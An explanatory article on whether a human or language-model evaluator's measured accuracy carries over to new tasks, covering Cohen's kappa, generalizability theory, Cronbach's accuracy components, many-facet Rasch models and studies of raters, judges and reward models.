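# Does an evaluator's measured reliability carry over to other tasks and domains?

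## What does it mean for an evaluator's reliability to carry over?

An evaluator is any person or model that rates, grades, compares or checks the work of someone or something else. Suppose a human grader marks 100 history answers as pass or fail. Each is a known-answer case, meaning that somebody has independently established the correct rating, and the grader is right on 90 of them. The grader then marks a set of economics answers for which nobody has the correct ratings. How far should anyone trust those marks?

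Versions of this worry date back to at least 1890, when a paper on competitive examinations used the phrase "element of chance" for the fallibility of marking. Eckes (2017) borrows the phrase in *Rater effects* and notes that human ratings now help decide university admission, professional certification and immigration cases. More recently, language models have also taken on a good deal of grading, mostly of answers that other language models wrote.

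If the 100 answers were drawn at random from the history pile and the grader marked 90 of them correctly, its accuracy on the rest of the pile is probably between about 83% and 94% (the 95% confidence interval). This is an average, so it doesn't show which marks are wrong. For that reason, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats the reliability of a single decision as a separate problem.

The interval is no use for economics, because the calculation assumed that the new answers come from the same pile as the old ones. Any forecast about economics has to rest on a view of why the grader got 90. Careful reading and a good grasp of the marking scheme would presumably help in both subjects, while knowing the causes of the First World War would help only in history. The score of 90 combines these abilities, and one score from one subject isn't enough to separate their effects. The next section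 describes statistics that can separate them, given several evaluators and several tasks.

Testing organisations differ on whether qualifying to score one question can count towards scoring another. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, scorers of the state's school tests must qualify separately for each question. They get two attempts at a set of qualifying answers, and a scorer who fails both may not score that question, even if they qualified on others. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the American testing organisation ETS, is a little more permissive. It lets the qualifying answers come from a different task if the marking scheme is generic and needs no specific content knowledge. In one of its case studies, which fits the example above, the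 staff of a social studies test gave scorers extra background material because someone who knew American history might not know much economics. These rules show how cautious the organisations are, but not how much accuracy a grader loses when moving to a new task.

### Accuracy, consistency and severity

People use "reliability" to mean both accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is how close an evaluator's ratings are to the correct ratings. Consistency is how well an evaluator agrees with itself when it sees the same work twice, or with other evaluators. The literature on language models that serve as evaluators uses the term even more broadly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses it to cover four properties, including whether different evaluators make their errors independently.

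Severity is an evaluator's tendency to give lower ratings than other evaluators give the same work, and leniency is the tendency to give higher ones. According to Eckes, most researchers consider severity the most pervasive and harmful rater effect.

An invented example shows how these differ. Five essays deserve 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 marks. One evaluator gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on Monday and the same marks on Friday. This evaluator is perfectly consistent but gets every mark wrong. Because the only fault is severity, anyone who knows about it can add two to each mark and recover the correct ones. A second evaluator gives 6, 8, 4, 5 and 7 on both days. These marks are also perfectly consistent, and their average of 6 is correct, but each one is wrong and no single adjustment would correct them all. The second evaluator may be marking something other than the quality of the essays, such as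 the handwriting.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that if a language model always picked the first answer, it would score perfectly on test-retest reliability, which measures how often an evaluator agrees with itself over repeated runs. It would also have the largest possible position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. If the better answer comes first half the time, the model is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

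Agreement between evaluators is no safer a guide, because two graders who learned the same misreading of the marking scheme will agree with each other and both be wrong. ETS warns that agreement between scorers cannot confirm that they are using the scheme as intended, and the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) criticizes relying on agreement statistics for the same reason. Both recommend mixing answers that experts have already scored into the ones being graded. In two of ETS's case studies, about one in twenty or one in ten answers had been scored by experts beforehand.

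This matters for transfer because consistency is easier to measure on a new task than accuracy. Anyone can give the economics pile to two graders, or to one grader twice, and compare the marks without an answer key. High consistency doesn't show that the 90 has carried over, because the handwriting marker would also be consistent.

A "known" answer in essay marking is usually a consensus among experts, and ETS advises its staff to keep rechecking such scores because some turn out to be unsuitable or out of date. So accuracy here means closeness to the best available judgement, which is a weaker standard than closeness to the correct answer to a sum. Severity can also vary with the type of task, and Eckes includes such swings between harsh and lenient marking among the known effects. This is one form of rater-by-task interaction, the part of an evaluator's accuracy or severity that is specific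 to one task. Adding two marks would correct the first evaluator's history marks but might make the economics marks less accurate.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Even the 90 in the opening example could mean very little. If 90 of the 100 history answers deserved to pass, a grader who passed every answer without reading it would have been right on 90.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It measures agreement between two sets of ratings after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

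κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two sets agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree on average if each set's passes and fails were shuffled at random among the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. For the grader who passes everything, p_e is (1.0 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0.

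*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) works through a real case. Two veterinary examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding.

| | Second examiner: yes | Second examiner: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| First examiner: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
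| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, so p_o is 0.883. Chance agreement is (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60), or 0.858. Kappa is therefore 0.025 / 0.142, or about 0.18. It is low because the examiners rarely agreed on which eyes to reject. At least one examiner said "no" to eight eyes, but both said "no" to only one of them. Nearly all of the 88% agreement comes from healthy eyes that were never in much doubt.

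Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes, but with 27 joint "yes" verdicts and 26 joint "no" verdicts. Chance agreement fell to 0.50 and kappa rose to 0.77, while raw agreement stayed the same.

When an evaluator moves from a subject where nearly everyone passes to one where half fail, either kappa or raw accuracy can change a lot while the other stays the same. Neither figure can be compared across tasks without knowing the mix of correct answers in each. Kappa also has the problem described in the previous part. It measures accuracy when an evaluator is compared with an answer key, but only agreement when two evaluators are compared with each other, as with the dogs.

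### Rank order, level and calibration

The claim that an evaluator's reliability transfers can be about rank order, level or calibration, and people often argue for one of these with evidence for another.

Rank order transfers if the evaluators who are best on one task are also best on another. Level transfers if an evaluator is about as accurate on the new task as on the old one. Calibration transfers if a given statement of confidence, such as "90% sure", corresponds to the same probability of being right on both tasks.

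The figures below are invented. Three evaluators mark pass-or-fail answers in two subjects and state how sure they are of each mark.

| Evaluator | History: marks correct | History: average stated confidence | Economics: marks correct | Economics: average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

Rank order transfers perfectly here, since A beats B and B beats C in both subjects, but the level of accuracy does not, since every evaluator loses 20 points. A researcher who reported only the correlation between the two columns of accuracy would find a correlation of 1 and might well conclude that grading is a general skill. Yet after the 20-point drop, evaluator C does no better than chance on a pass-or-fail task with equal numbers of each.

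Calibration can carry over for one evaluator and not for another. A is as confident in the economics marks as in the history marks but is wrong three times as often. B gets worse by the same amount, but B's confidence drops to match, at least on average (a full check would group the marks by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share that were right in each group). For many purposes B is the more useful evaluator in economics despite being less accurate, because B's doubts are informative. Poor calibration can also carry over. An evaluator who says "90%" and is right 75% of the time in every subject is consistently overconfident, so a user can read 90% as 75%.

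Accuracy levels can also carry over when the rank order does not. If three evaluators' accuracies were 81%, 80% and 79% in history and 79%, 80% and 81% in economics, every level would carry over to within two points, but the rank order would be reversed. That reversal matters little, because small accidents decide the order when evaluators are nearly equal. This is one reason correlations from groups of similar evaluators need correcting before anyone reads much into them.

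Which claim matters depends on the decision. Someone hiring one of the three graders for economics needs only the rank order. Someone deciding whether to publish the marks needs the level, because even the best of the three may be too poor to use. A supervisor who wants to send the doubtful marks to a second reader needs calibration. The opening example has only one grader, so rank order doesn't apply, and people usually want to know whether the 90 stays near 90.

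### Language models as evaluators

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, usually those of other models. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the context (mainly the instructions in the prompt), ⊕ stands for combining the two into one input, and P is the language model, which generates the evaluation E. That evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between answers or a written comment. A typical prompt asks for a mark from 1 to 5 on a news summary, or asks which of two summaries is better.

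The C in that formula is easy to overlook, but the same model with a different marking scheme is, for measurement purposes, a different evaluator. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, ties validation to the whole combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, generation settings and pass threshold. So if a judge gets 90 of 100 in history and its owner then rewrites the prompt to suit economics, both the subject and the evaluator have changed. A language model can also return different verdicts on identical input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the stability of those verdicts repeated-trial reliability, which is a kind of consistency in the terms used here.

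A reward model is a close relative. Developers take a language model and train it to put out a single number for an answer instead of text. The usual training data are pairs of answers with a record of which one a person preferred, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the other. The standard formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

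where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer A. Developers then train another model to write answers that get high scores. Only the gap appears in the formula, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. A reward model that orders pairs of history answers very well therefore supplies no pass mark for history, let alone one that would hold in economics. Its "correct" ratings are also only records of what people liked.

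The difference between rating one answer (pointwise judging) and comparing two (pairwise judging) also affects human evaluators. An evaluator who is too severe and takes two marks off every answer will still pick the right winner, so the same evaluator can be very bad at rating and very good at comparing. But comparison introduces position bias, which is why researchers often run each pair in both orders, and a forced choice produces a winner even when both answers are bad. Guessing gets half of all pairs right but only about a fifth of marks on an evenly used five-point scale, so 90% accuracy on pairs isn't equivalent to 90% on ratings. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling all require absolute judgements. Pairwise tests largely don't measure an evaluator's ability to make them.

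This matters for supervising AI systems. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), pairwise judges are used to evaluate models automatically and to train them on AI feedback instead of human feedback. The choice of evaluator matters little when a program can run the code or check the final number. But no such check exists for a research plan or a long legal argument, so developers have to rely on a human or language-model judge whose accuracy they measured on something else. If that accuracy is lower on the new task without developers noticing, an evaluation ranks models wrongly. The effect on training is worse, because the model learns whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. Developers also cannot choose their test cases freely, because they need cases with known answers, and judges are most needed for work where nobody could establish the answer.

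## How can a general ability be told from a task-specific one?

Researchers usually separate general grading skill from subject knowledge with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Testing organisations mostly apply it to pupils and treat the raters as one source of error in the pupils' marks. To study evaluators, a researcher puts them in the pupils' place and scores them by their accuracy on cases with known answers.

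### Splitting an accuracy score into parts

Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, writes a person's score on a test item as the sum of five parts. With evaluators in place of persons and tasks in place of items, the equation is

accuracy = μ + E + T + ET + ε

Here μ is the overall mean. E is how far the evaluator's average over all tasks lies above or below that mean. T is how far the task's average over all evaluators lies above or below it, so T is negative for a task that most evaluators find hard. ET is the evaluator-by-task interaction, such as a historian's extra accuracy on history answers. ε is noise, which includes luck in which cases came up and how tired the evaluator was.

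The three invented graders from the previous section scored 90%, 80% and 70% in history and 70%, 60% and 50% in economics. The overall mean is 70, history adds 10, and grader A adds another 10, which gives A's history score of 90 exactly. These scores contain no interaction or noise. If all three had scored 60% in economics instead, A's average would be 75, so A's evaluator effect (E) would be only +5. The model would then predict 85 for A in history, and the other 5 points would be interaction (ET) or noise (ε).

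Each part has a variance, which measures how much it differs between evaluators, tasks or combinations of the two. V_E is large if some evaluators are better than others across tasks, and V_T is large if some tasks are harder for everyone. V_ET is large if different evaluators do well on different tasks, and V_ε is large if scores would change a lot on a repeat of the same task. The model assumes that the parts are independent, so the four variances add up to the total variance in scores.

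If a researcher correlates the evaluators' scores on two tasks, μ and T make no difference, because they are the same for everyone within a task. Only E is common to both tasks. The expected correlation is therefore

r = V_E / (V_E + V_ET + V_ε)

Averaging over n tasks leaves V_E alone and divides the other two by n. The result is the generalizability coefficient:

G = V_E / (V_E + (V_ET + V_ε)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

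The right-hand version is the Spearman–Brown formula. Psychometricians normally use it to relate a test's reliability to its length, as Evans (2021) does in *Spearman-Brown formula*. A researcher can also use it to calculate how many tasks are needed to rank evaluators dependably. To reach a coefficient of 0.8, a researcher needs 4 tasks if the between-task correlation is 0.5, since 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, and 16 tasks if the correlation is 0.2.

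The 0.8 is the expected correlation between the evaluators' average on 16 tasks and their average on 16 other tasks. Someone hiring a grader for economics, however, usually wants to predict performance on one new task. The correlation between the 16-task average and scores on one new task is only √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and even an unlimited number of old tasks would raise it to just 0.45.

The formula also assumes that the old and new tasks come from the same pool, similar to the assumption behind the confidence interval in the previous section. The variances can also change between tasks. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which compared human, machine-learning and language-model scorers, the variance in severity between scorers was 0.249 on one task and 6.343 on another. Those figures are for severity, but I see no reason to expect variances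 in accuracy to be steadier.

### Why a harder task changes the level but not the order

T adds the same amount to every evaluator's score, so a hard task lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. The coefficient above therefore omits V_T. Verhelst gives a second coefficient that counts V_T as error, for decisions about absolute level. In a worked example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), the coefficient is 0.74 for ranking people and 0.68 for judging their absolute level.

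The gap can be much larger in practice. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for evaluators' general accuracy, 10 points for task difficulty, and 5 points for interaction and noise combined. The correlation between tasks is then 100 / 125 = 0.8, but the difference between one evaluator's scores on two random tasks has a standard deviation of about 16 points.

The additive model is only an approximation for percentages. Everyone scores close to 100% on a very easy task and close to chance on a very hard pass-or-fail task, so the differences between evaluators shrink on both. Some methods, including the many-facet Rasch model in the next section, avoid this by using the odds of a rating instead of percentages.

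### Short tests make abilities look more specific than they are

The observed correlation between evaluators' scores on two tasks depends both on how closely the underlying abilities are related and on how reliably each test measures them. Suppose evaluators' real accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each evaluator marks 50 known-answer cases, luck adds a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The reliability of the scores (the correlation expected if the same evaluators marked 50 fresh cases of the same kind) is then 0.44. With 200 cases it would be 0.76. Studies of how well people judge personality often have this problem. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* describes accuracy scores for a single trait as fairly unstable when judges see only a few people, and cites studies with six people and with three.

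The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were long enough to remove the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.60 and their observed correlation is 0.30, correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The observed correlation of 0.30 means that V_E, the variance from general ability, is 30% of the total. The reliability of 0.60 means that V_E and V_ET, the task-specific variance, together make up 60%, because both persist when the same evaluator repeats the same task. So V_ET is 30% and noise is the remaining 40%. Without the noise, general ability would account for half the variance.

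At a correlation of 0.30, a researcher would need 10 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.8, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Much longer tests would raise the correlation toward 0.50, so 4 or 5 tasks would be enough. The correlation would never pass 0.50, however many cases each test had, because adding history cases doesn't change an evaluator's particular weakness in economics.

The corrected correlation is accurate only if the reliability estimates behind it are. If the true reliabilities were 0.60 but a small study estimated them at 0.40, the corrected figure would be 0.75, and grading ability would look far more general than it is. The corrected correlation also describes tests with no measurement error, so someone who has to choose an evaluator using one short test must rely on the uncorrected figure.

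### Similar evaluators lower the correlation too

A correlation is lower when the evaluators have similar abilities, an effect called range restriction. If V_E equals V_ET + V_ε in one group of evaluators, r is 0.5. In a second group, whose general abilities have half the standard deviation, V_E is a quarter as large. If V_ET and V_ε are the same as before, r is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Although nothing about the grading has changed, the number of tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.8 rises from 4 to 16.

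Employers often create this problem by screening raters. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to pupils' short written answers in American English tests. Experts had already scored those answers, so Palermo measured accuracy as the distance between the rater's score and the experts' score. Differences between raters accounted for 2.9% of the variance, differences between test questions for another 2.9%, and differences between individual answers for 22.1%, with a residual of 71.4%.

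The 2.9% is a share of the variance in single scores, which are very noisy, so it doesn't show that raters hardly differ. On the 0–2 scale, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 points between raters, whose average error was 0.16. A rater one standard deviation better than average would be off by about 0.10, and a rater one standard deviation worse by about 0.22. That difference seems to me large enough to matter. Palermo's model had no separate term for raters' strengths on particular questions, so we can't tell from it whether the better raters were better on every question.

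These raters had also passed a screen that required 70% on at least one of two sets of ten answers. This should have removed some of the weakest raters and reduced the variance between the rest, though weak raters could still pass. If the two attempts were independent and nothing else disqualified a rater, someone with a true accuracy of 60% would pass about 62% of the time. An unscreened group would probably have differed more, but these data don't show how much more.

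A related mistake occurs with language-model judges when the spread of the answers changes rather than the spread of the evaluators. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a common reliability statistic for yes-or-no items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key, which contained no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. It therefore mostly measured a property of the answers rather than the judge's reliability.

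### One session per task cannot separate interaction from noise

Suppose an evaluator does worse in economics than in history, relative to the other evaluators. The cause could be a lasting weakness in economics (ET) or a headache on the day (ε). If every evaluator did each task only once, there is one score for each combination of evaluator and task, and that score includes both ET and ε. A researcher can then estimate the sum V_ET + V_ε, but not V_ET and V_ε separately.

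If the whole sum is noise, grading is one general ability, and better measurement would show that. If the sum is all interaction, the low correlation is real and grading ability is task-specific.

Research on pupils has run into this problem. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, gave 186 pupils three practical science tasks, such as finding out what conditions sow bugs prefer. They found that scores varied a lot from task to task, and attributed most of the measurement error to the choice of tasks. Cronbach and three other researchers objected in 1997 that pupils usually do each task on only one occasion, so the effect of the task may partly be an effect of the day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* addresses that objection. Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue tested pupils on electric circuits twice, about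 a month apart. When they counted the occasion as a source of error, the scores looked less dependable and the main sources of error looked different.

Repeating each task helps distinguish task-specific ability from noise, but the kind of repetition matters. Comparing two halves of one session's cases shows how much the scores depend on which cases were chosen, but it misses anything that affects the whole session, such as the evaluator having a headache. Rerunning a language model on identical cases measures only the randomness in its output. Repeating the task with new cases on another day captures more of the noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a design in which every judge scores every essay several times, which separates a judge's particular view of an essay from run-to-run variation.

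### Cronbach's components of accuracy

So far accuracy has been a single number for each task. Cronbach argued in the 1950s that such a number combines several components. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) gives the algebra behind his best-known paper on this, published in 1955. He studied people who predict how others will fill in a questionnaire, but the method also works for marks. In this invented example, an evaluator marks three essays out of 10 on two criteria.

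| | Argument: correct mark | Argument: mark given | Language: correct mark | Language: mark given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Essay 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Essay 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The average squared error is 3.33, and it divides into four components.

- Elevation is the error in the overall average. The evaluator's marks average 5.5 and the correct ones 6.5, which contributes 1.00. This is severity.
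- Differential elevation is the error in how the essays compare overall. The correct averages for the three essays are 6, 6.5 and 7, but the evaluator's are 6, 5.5 and 5, which is the reverse order. This contributes 0.67.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error in how the criteria compare for a typical essay. Language is really one mark better than argument, and the evaluator has it one mark worse. This contributes 1.00.
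- Differential accuracy is what remains, the error in judging which essay is strong on which criterion. The evaluator notices that essay 1 is relatively good on language and essay 3 on argument, but makes the contrast a third of its true size. This contributes 0.67.

(The names are unfortunate, since a high "accuracy" here means a large error.)

The components depend on different things, so they need not carry over together. Elevation depends on how an evaluator uses the scale, and a habit of severity might persist across subjects. Stereotype accuracy depends on knowing what typical work looks like. A history teacher knows this for history essays but may not for economics essays, though a few examples could teach it. Cronbach cites an experiment in which judges estimated what proportion of people would pass various test items. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the true proportions,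 and the poorest judges' 0.56. After the judges learned the real difficulty of a few items, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.73, so most of the gap had come from lacking a reference point.

Differential accuracy is closest to what people usually mean by good judgement, but a small example from Cronbach shows how a stable score on it can come from a habit that involves little skill. Eight candidates for an interviewing job interviewed each other and predicted their partners' answers to eight questions about the interview. Their differential accuracy was quite consistent from one question to another, with a reliability of 0.73. Cronbach then separated how widely the judges spread their predictions from how well they told people apart. The spread had a reliability of 0.79, while the ability to tell people apart had a reliability of only 0.18. Some judges were reliably more accurate because they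 always made cautious predictions. As Cronbach said, eight people are far too few to generalise from.

Caution helps a judge with weak information because estimates kept close to the average tend to have smaller errors. Suppose pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16 and a teacher's estimates correlate 0.4 with them. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the real IQs, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 17.5 points. Giving every pupil the average would produce an error of 16. The error is smallest, at 14.7, when the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. An evaluator who spreads marks widely and accurately in history, then spreads them just as widely in economics with less insight, could do worse in economics than one who gives every answer the average mark.

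### What factor analysis adds

The generalizability coefficient depends on the average correlation between tasks, which can hide clusters of related tasks. For example, many evaluators might mark history essays, economics essays, algebra and computer code. If the two essay tasks correlate 0.6 with each other, the two technical tasks do too, and every correlation between an essay task and a technical one is 0.1, then the average is 0.27 and the coefficient for the four tasks together is 0.59. Four tasks that all correlated 0.27 would give the same coefficient, even though in the example how well an evaluator marks history essays is a good guide to how well they mark economics essays but a very poor guide to how well they mark code.

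Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest set of underlying abilities that would reproduce the pattern of correlations. It gives each task a loading on each ability, which measures how strongly scores on that task depend on that ability. If one ability were behind all four tasks, each correlation would be the product of two loadings. The history–economics correlation times the algebra–code correlation would then have to equal the history–algebra correlation times the economics–code correlation. Here the two products are 0.36 and 0.01, so one ability isn't enough and two would fit much better.

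A high reliability coefficient from a long list of tasks cannot replace this check. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that reliability approaches 1 as a test with randomly sampled items gets longer, even if the items measure many different abilities. A ranking of evaluators by their average score on forty assorted grading tasks could therefore be very reliable even if no general grading ability exists.

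Factor analysis needs many evaluators, since correlations from ten or twenty are too unstable to reveal clusters. It also cannot assign a loading to a task that nobody has tested. If the new task is marking legal arguments, someone still has to argue that it belongs with the essays, or test evaluators on some legal arguments whose correct marks are known.

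## Do human raters stay equally severe and accurate from one task to another?

Much of the evidence comes from language and writing examinations, where a candidate's university place can depend on which rater marks their work. Researchers often analyse the marks with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and can test whether it stays the same from task to task.

### The many-facet Rasch model

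Georg Rasch's original model, from 1960, had two components: the people who take a test and the questions they answer. Linacre extended it in 1989 to any number of components, or facets. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) defines a facet as anything in the assessment that may systematically affect the marks. A speaking interview has at least five, namely examinees, tasks, interviewers, scoring criteria and raters. With examinees, tasks and raters only, the model is

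ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − β_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the examinee gets mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down. The left-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher mark, in units called logits. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the ability of examinee n
- β_i, the difficulty of task i
- α_j, the severity of rater j
- τ_k, the difficulty of the scale step from mark k−1 to mark k, since moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 3 to 4

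When an examinee's ability exactly balances the difficulty of the task and the step, a rater of average severity (α = 0) is equally likely to give the higher or the lower of two adjacent marks. A rater with a severity of 1 logit has a 27% chance of giving the higher mark (odds of e^−1, or 0.37 to 1).

The severity term has a subscript for the rater but none for the task, so the model assumes that each rater is equally harsh on every task. To test that assumption, a researcher adds a rater-by-task term:

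ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − β_i − α_j − τ_k − ω_ij

Here ω_ij is the extra severity of rater j on task i. A rater with an overall severity of 0.2 and an ω of 0.5 on one task has a severity of 0.7 on that task. If every ω is zero, each rater is equally severe on all the tasks in the data.

A program first fits the model without ω. It then compares the marks each rater gave on each task with the marks this model predicts, and flags any combination of rater and task where the two differ by more than about two standard errors. It will flag about 5% of combinations by chance alone, so a few flags mean little.

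The model compares raters with each other rather than with a set of correct marks, and researchers usually set the average severity to zero. If all the raters in a group were equally lenient, the model would not detect their leniency.

### Engelhard's model of accuracy

Engelhard (1996), in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, used the same kind of model to study accuracy. Instead of the marks, he analysed how well they matched those of an expert panel. In the simplest version, a rater scores 1 for giving the same mark as the experts and 0 for any other mark, and the model becomes

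ln(P_accurate / P_inaccurate) = λ_j − δ_n − σ_i

where λ_j is the accuracy of rater j, δ_n is how hard paper n is to mark accurately, and σ_i is the same for task i. The step term drops out because there are only two outcomes. Adding a rater-by-task term tests whether some raters are more accurate on particular tasks than their overall accuracy would predict.

Engelhard tried the method on 20 raters and 373 papers from a 1993 trial of Georgia's high-school graduation writing test. The raters differed in accuracy, and some papers were easier to mark accurately than others. He also gave a small example in which the raters' accuracy ranking might change with the known-answer papers used to test them, even within one writing test.

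Engelhard, Wang and Wind (2018), in *A Tale of Two Models*, applied the model to 20 trained raters who each marked the same 100 essays by 12- and 13-year-olds. The raters gave one mark for ideas and organisation and another for language. They matched the experts on 72% of the language marks but only 54% of the marks for ideas, so the level of accuracy didn't carry over even between two marks for the same essay. (Part of the gap may come from the scales, since there were five possible marks for ideas and four for language.)

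After allowing for the difficulty of each domain, three of the 20 raters were significantly more accurate in one than in the other, compared with about one expected by chance. This looks like weak evidence of an interaction between rater and domain, but the test could only detect differences of more than about 0.6 logits. The standard deviation of the raters' overall accuracy was 0.22 logits, so a rater could be among the best in one domain and among the worst in the other without the test detecting it.

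The correlation between raters' accuracy in language and in ideas is more informative, and it is only about 0.07 when calculated from the measures that Engelhard, Wang and Wind published for each rater. Correcting for noise, using the measures' standard errors, raises it to about 0.2. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected figure runs from about −0.38 to 0.50, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But these data give no reason to assume that someone who marks language accurately will also mark ideas accurately.

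### Raters tested on two jobs

A direct test of transfer requires the same people to rate work on two tasks with known answers. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, did this with videotapes of people performing two jobs. Fourteen experts first rated each performer carefully on several aspects of the job. They agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, so Borman used their average ratings as the correct ratings. Then 146 college students watched the tapes and rated the same performers.

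Borman measured the students' differential accuracy (how well they told people apart on each aspect of the work). The intraclass correlation between accuracy on the two jobs was 0.46. Borman called this moderate and suggested the ability may be partly specific to the situation.

If accuracy was roughly normally distributed, about 65% of the students in the top half on one job would also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if accuracy on the two jobs was unrelated. By the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section, ranking the raters with a reliability of 0.8 would take about five jobs. Correcting for noise would raise the correlation of 0.46. For example, it would rise to 0.66 if accuracy within each job had a reliability of 0.7.

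Borman also measured three kinds of rating error:

- Halo, where an overall impression of someone colours the ratings of every aspect of their work.
- Restriction of range, where a rater bunches the ratings together. (This is a habit of the rater, unlike the statistical effect called range restriction in the previous section.)
- Leniency or severity.

Severity, halo and restriction of range were all consistent within a job. Halo and restriction of range were also reasonably consistent across the two jobs, but severity was not. This is surprising because people often talk about harshness as if it were a personality trait. It also means that correcting the second job's ratings for a student's harshness on the first job might have made those ratings worse.

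These raters were students with no stake in the ratings and presumably little knowledge of either job. If they had no settled idea of good performance, they may have had to invent a standard for each job, which would make their severity unstable. Professional raters have more settled standards, but employers screen out many of the weak raters, which lowers correlations. So it's hard to say whether the 0.46 would be higher or lower among professionals.

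### Mechanics looking for scripted errors

Borman and Hallam (1991), in *Observation Accuracy for Assessors of Work-Sample Performance*, filmed mechanics doing two jet-engine installation tasks, with errors scripted into some of the steps. Job experts confirmed the errors, and their agreed pass-or-fail verdicts served as the correct answers. Then 79 jet-engine mechanics watched the films and passed or failed each step.

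With pass-or-fail verdicts, accuracy has two parts. The hit rate is the share of faulty steps that a mechanic catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the mechanic wrongly fails. From these a researcher can calculate bias, which is the mechanic's general readiness to fail a step, and discrimination, which is how well the mechanic tells faulty steps from correct ones. A standard way to measure discrimination is

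d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve.

Borman and Hallam found that hit rates, false-alarm rates and bias were more consistent across the two tasks than accuracy was in earlier research on performance ratings. Discrimination was less consistent.

Suppose, for example, that mechanic A catches 90% of the errors and wrongly fails 30% of the correct steps, while mechanic B catches 70% and wrongly fails 10%. Both have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling faulty steps from correct ones, but A is readier to fail a step. If both behave the same way on a second task, their hit rates and false-alarm rates will be perfectly consistent across the two tasks, and all of that consistency will come from bias.

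A rater's accuracy can also change from one task to another even if their hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The table shows the share of verdicts that would be correct for tasks with different numbers of errors.

| | 10 faulty steps in 100 | 50 faulty steps in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic A | 72% | 80% |
| Mechanic B | 88% | 80% |

B looks much better than A when errors are rare but no better when they are common, even though neither mechanic has changed. A manager who moved both mechanics to a task with many errors would see B's accuracy drop and A's rise.

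The results for bias appear to conflict with Borman's earlier finding on severity, since a readiness to fail steps is a form of severity. But the mechanics were experts judging specific steps in two engine tasks from the same trade, while the students were non-experts rating overall effectiveness in two different jobs. We can't tell from these two studies which of those differences made severity more stable among the mechanics.

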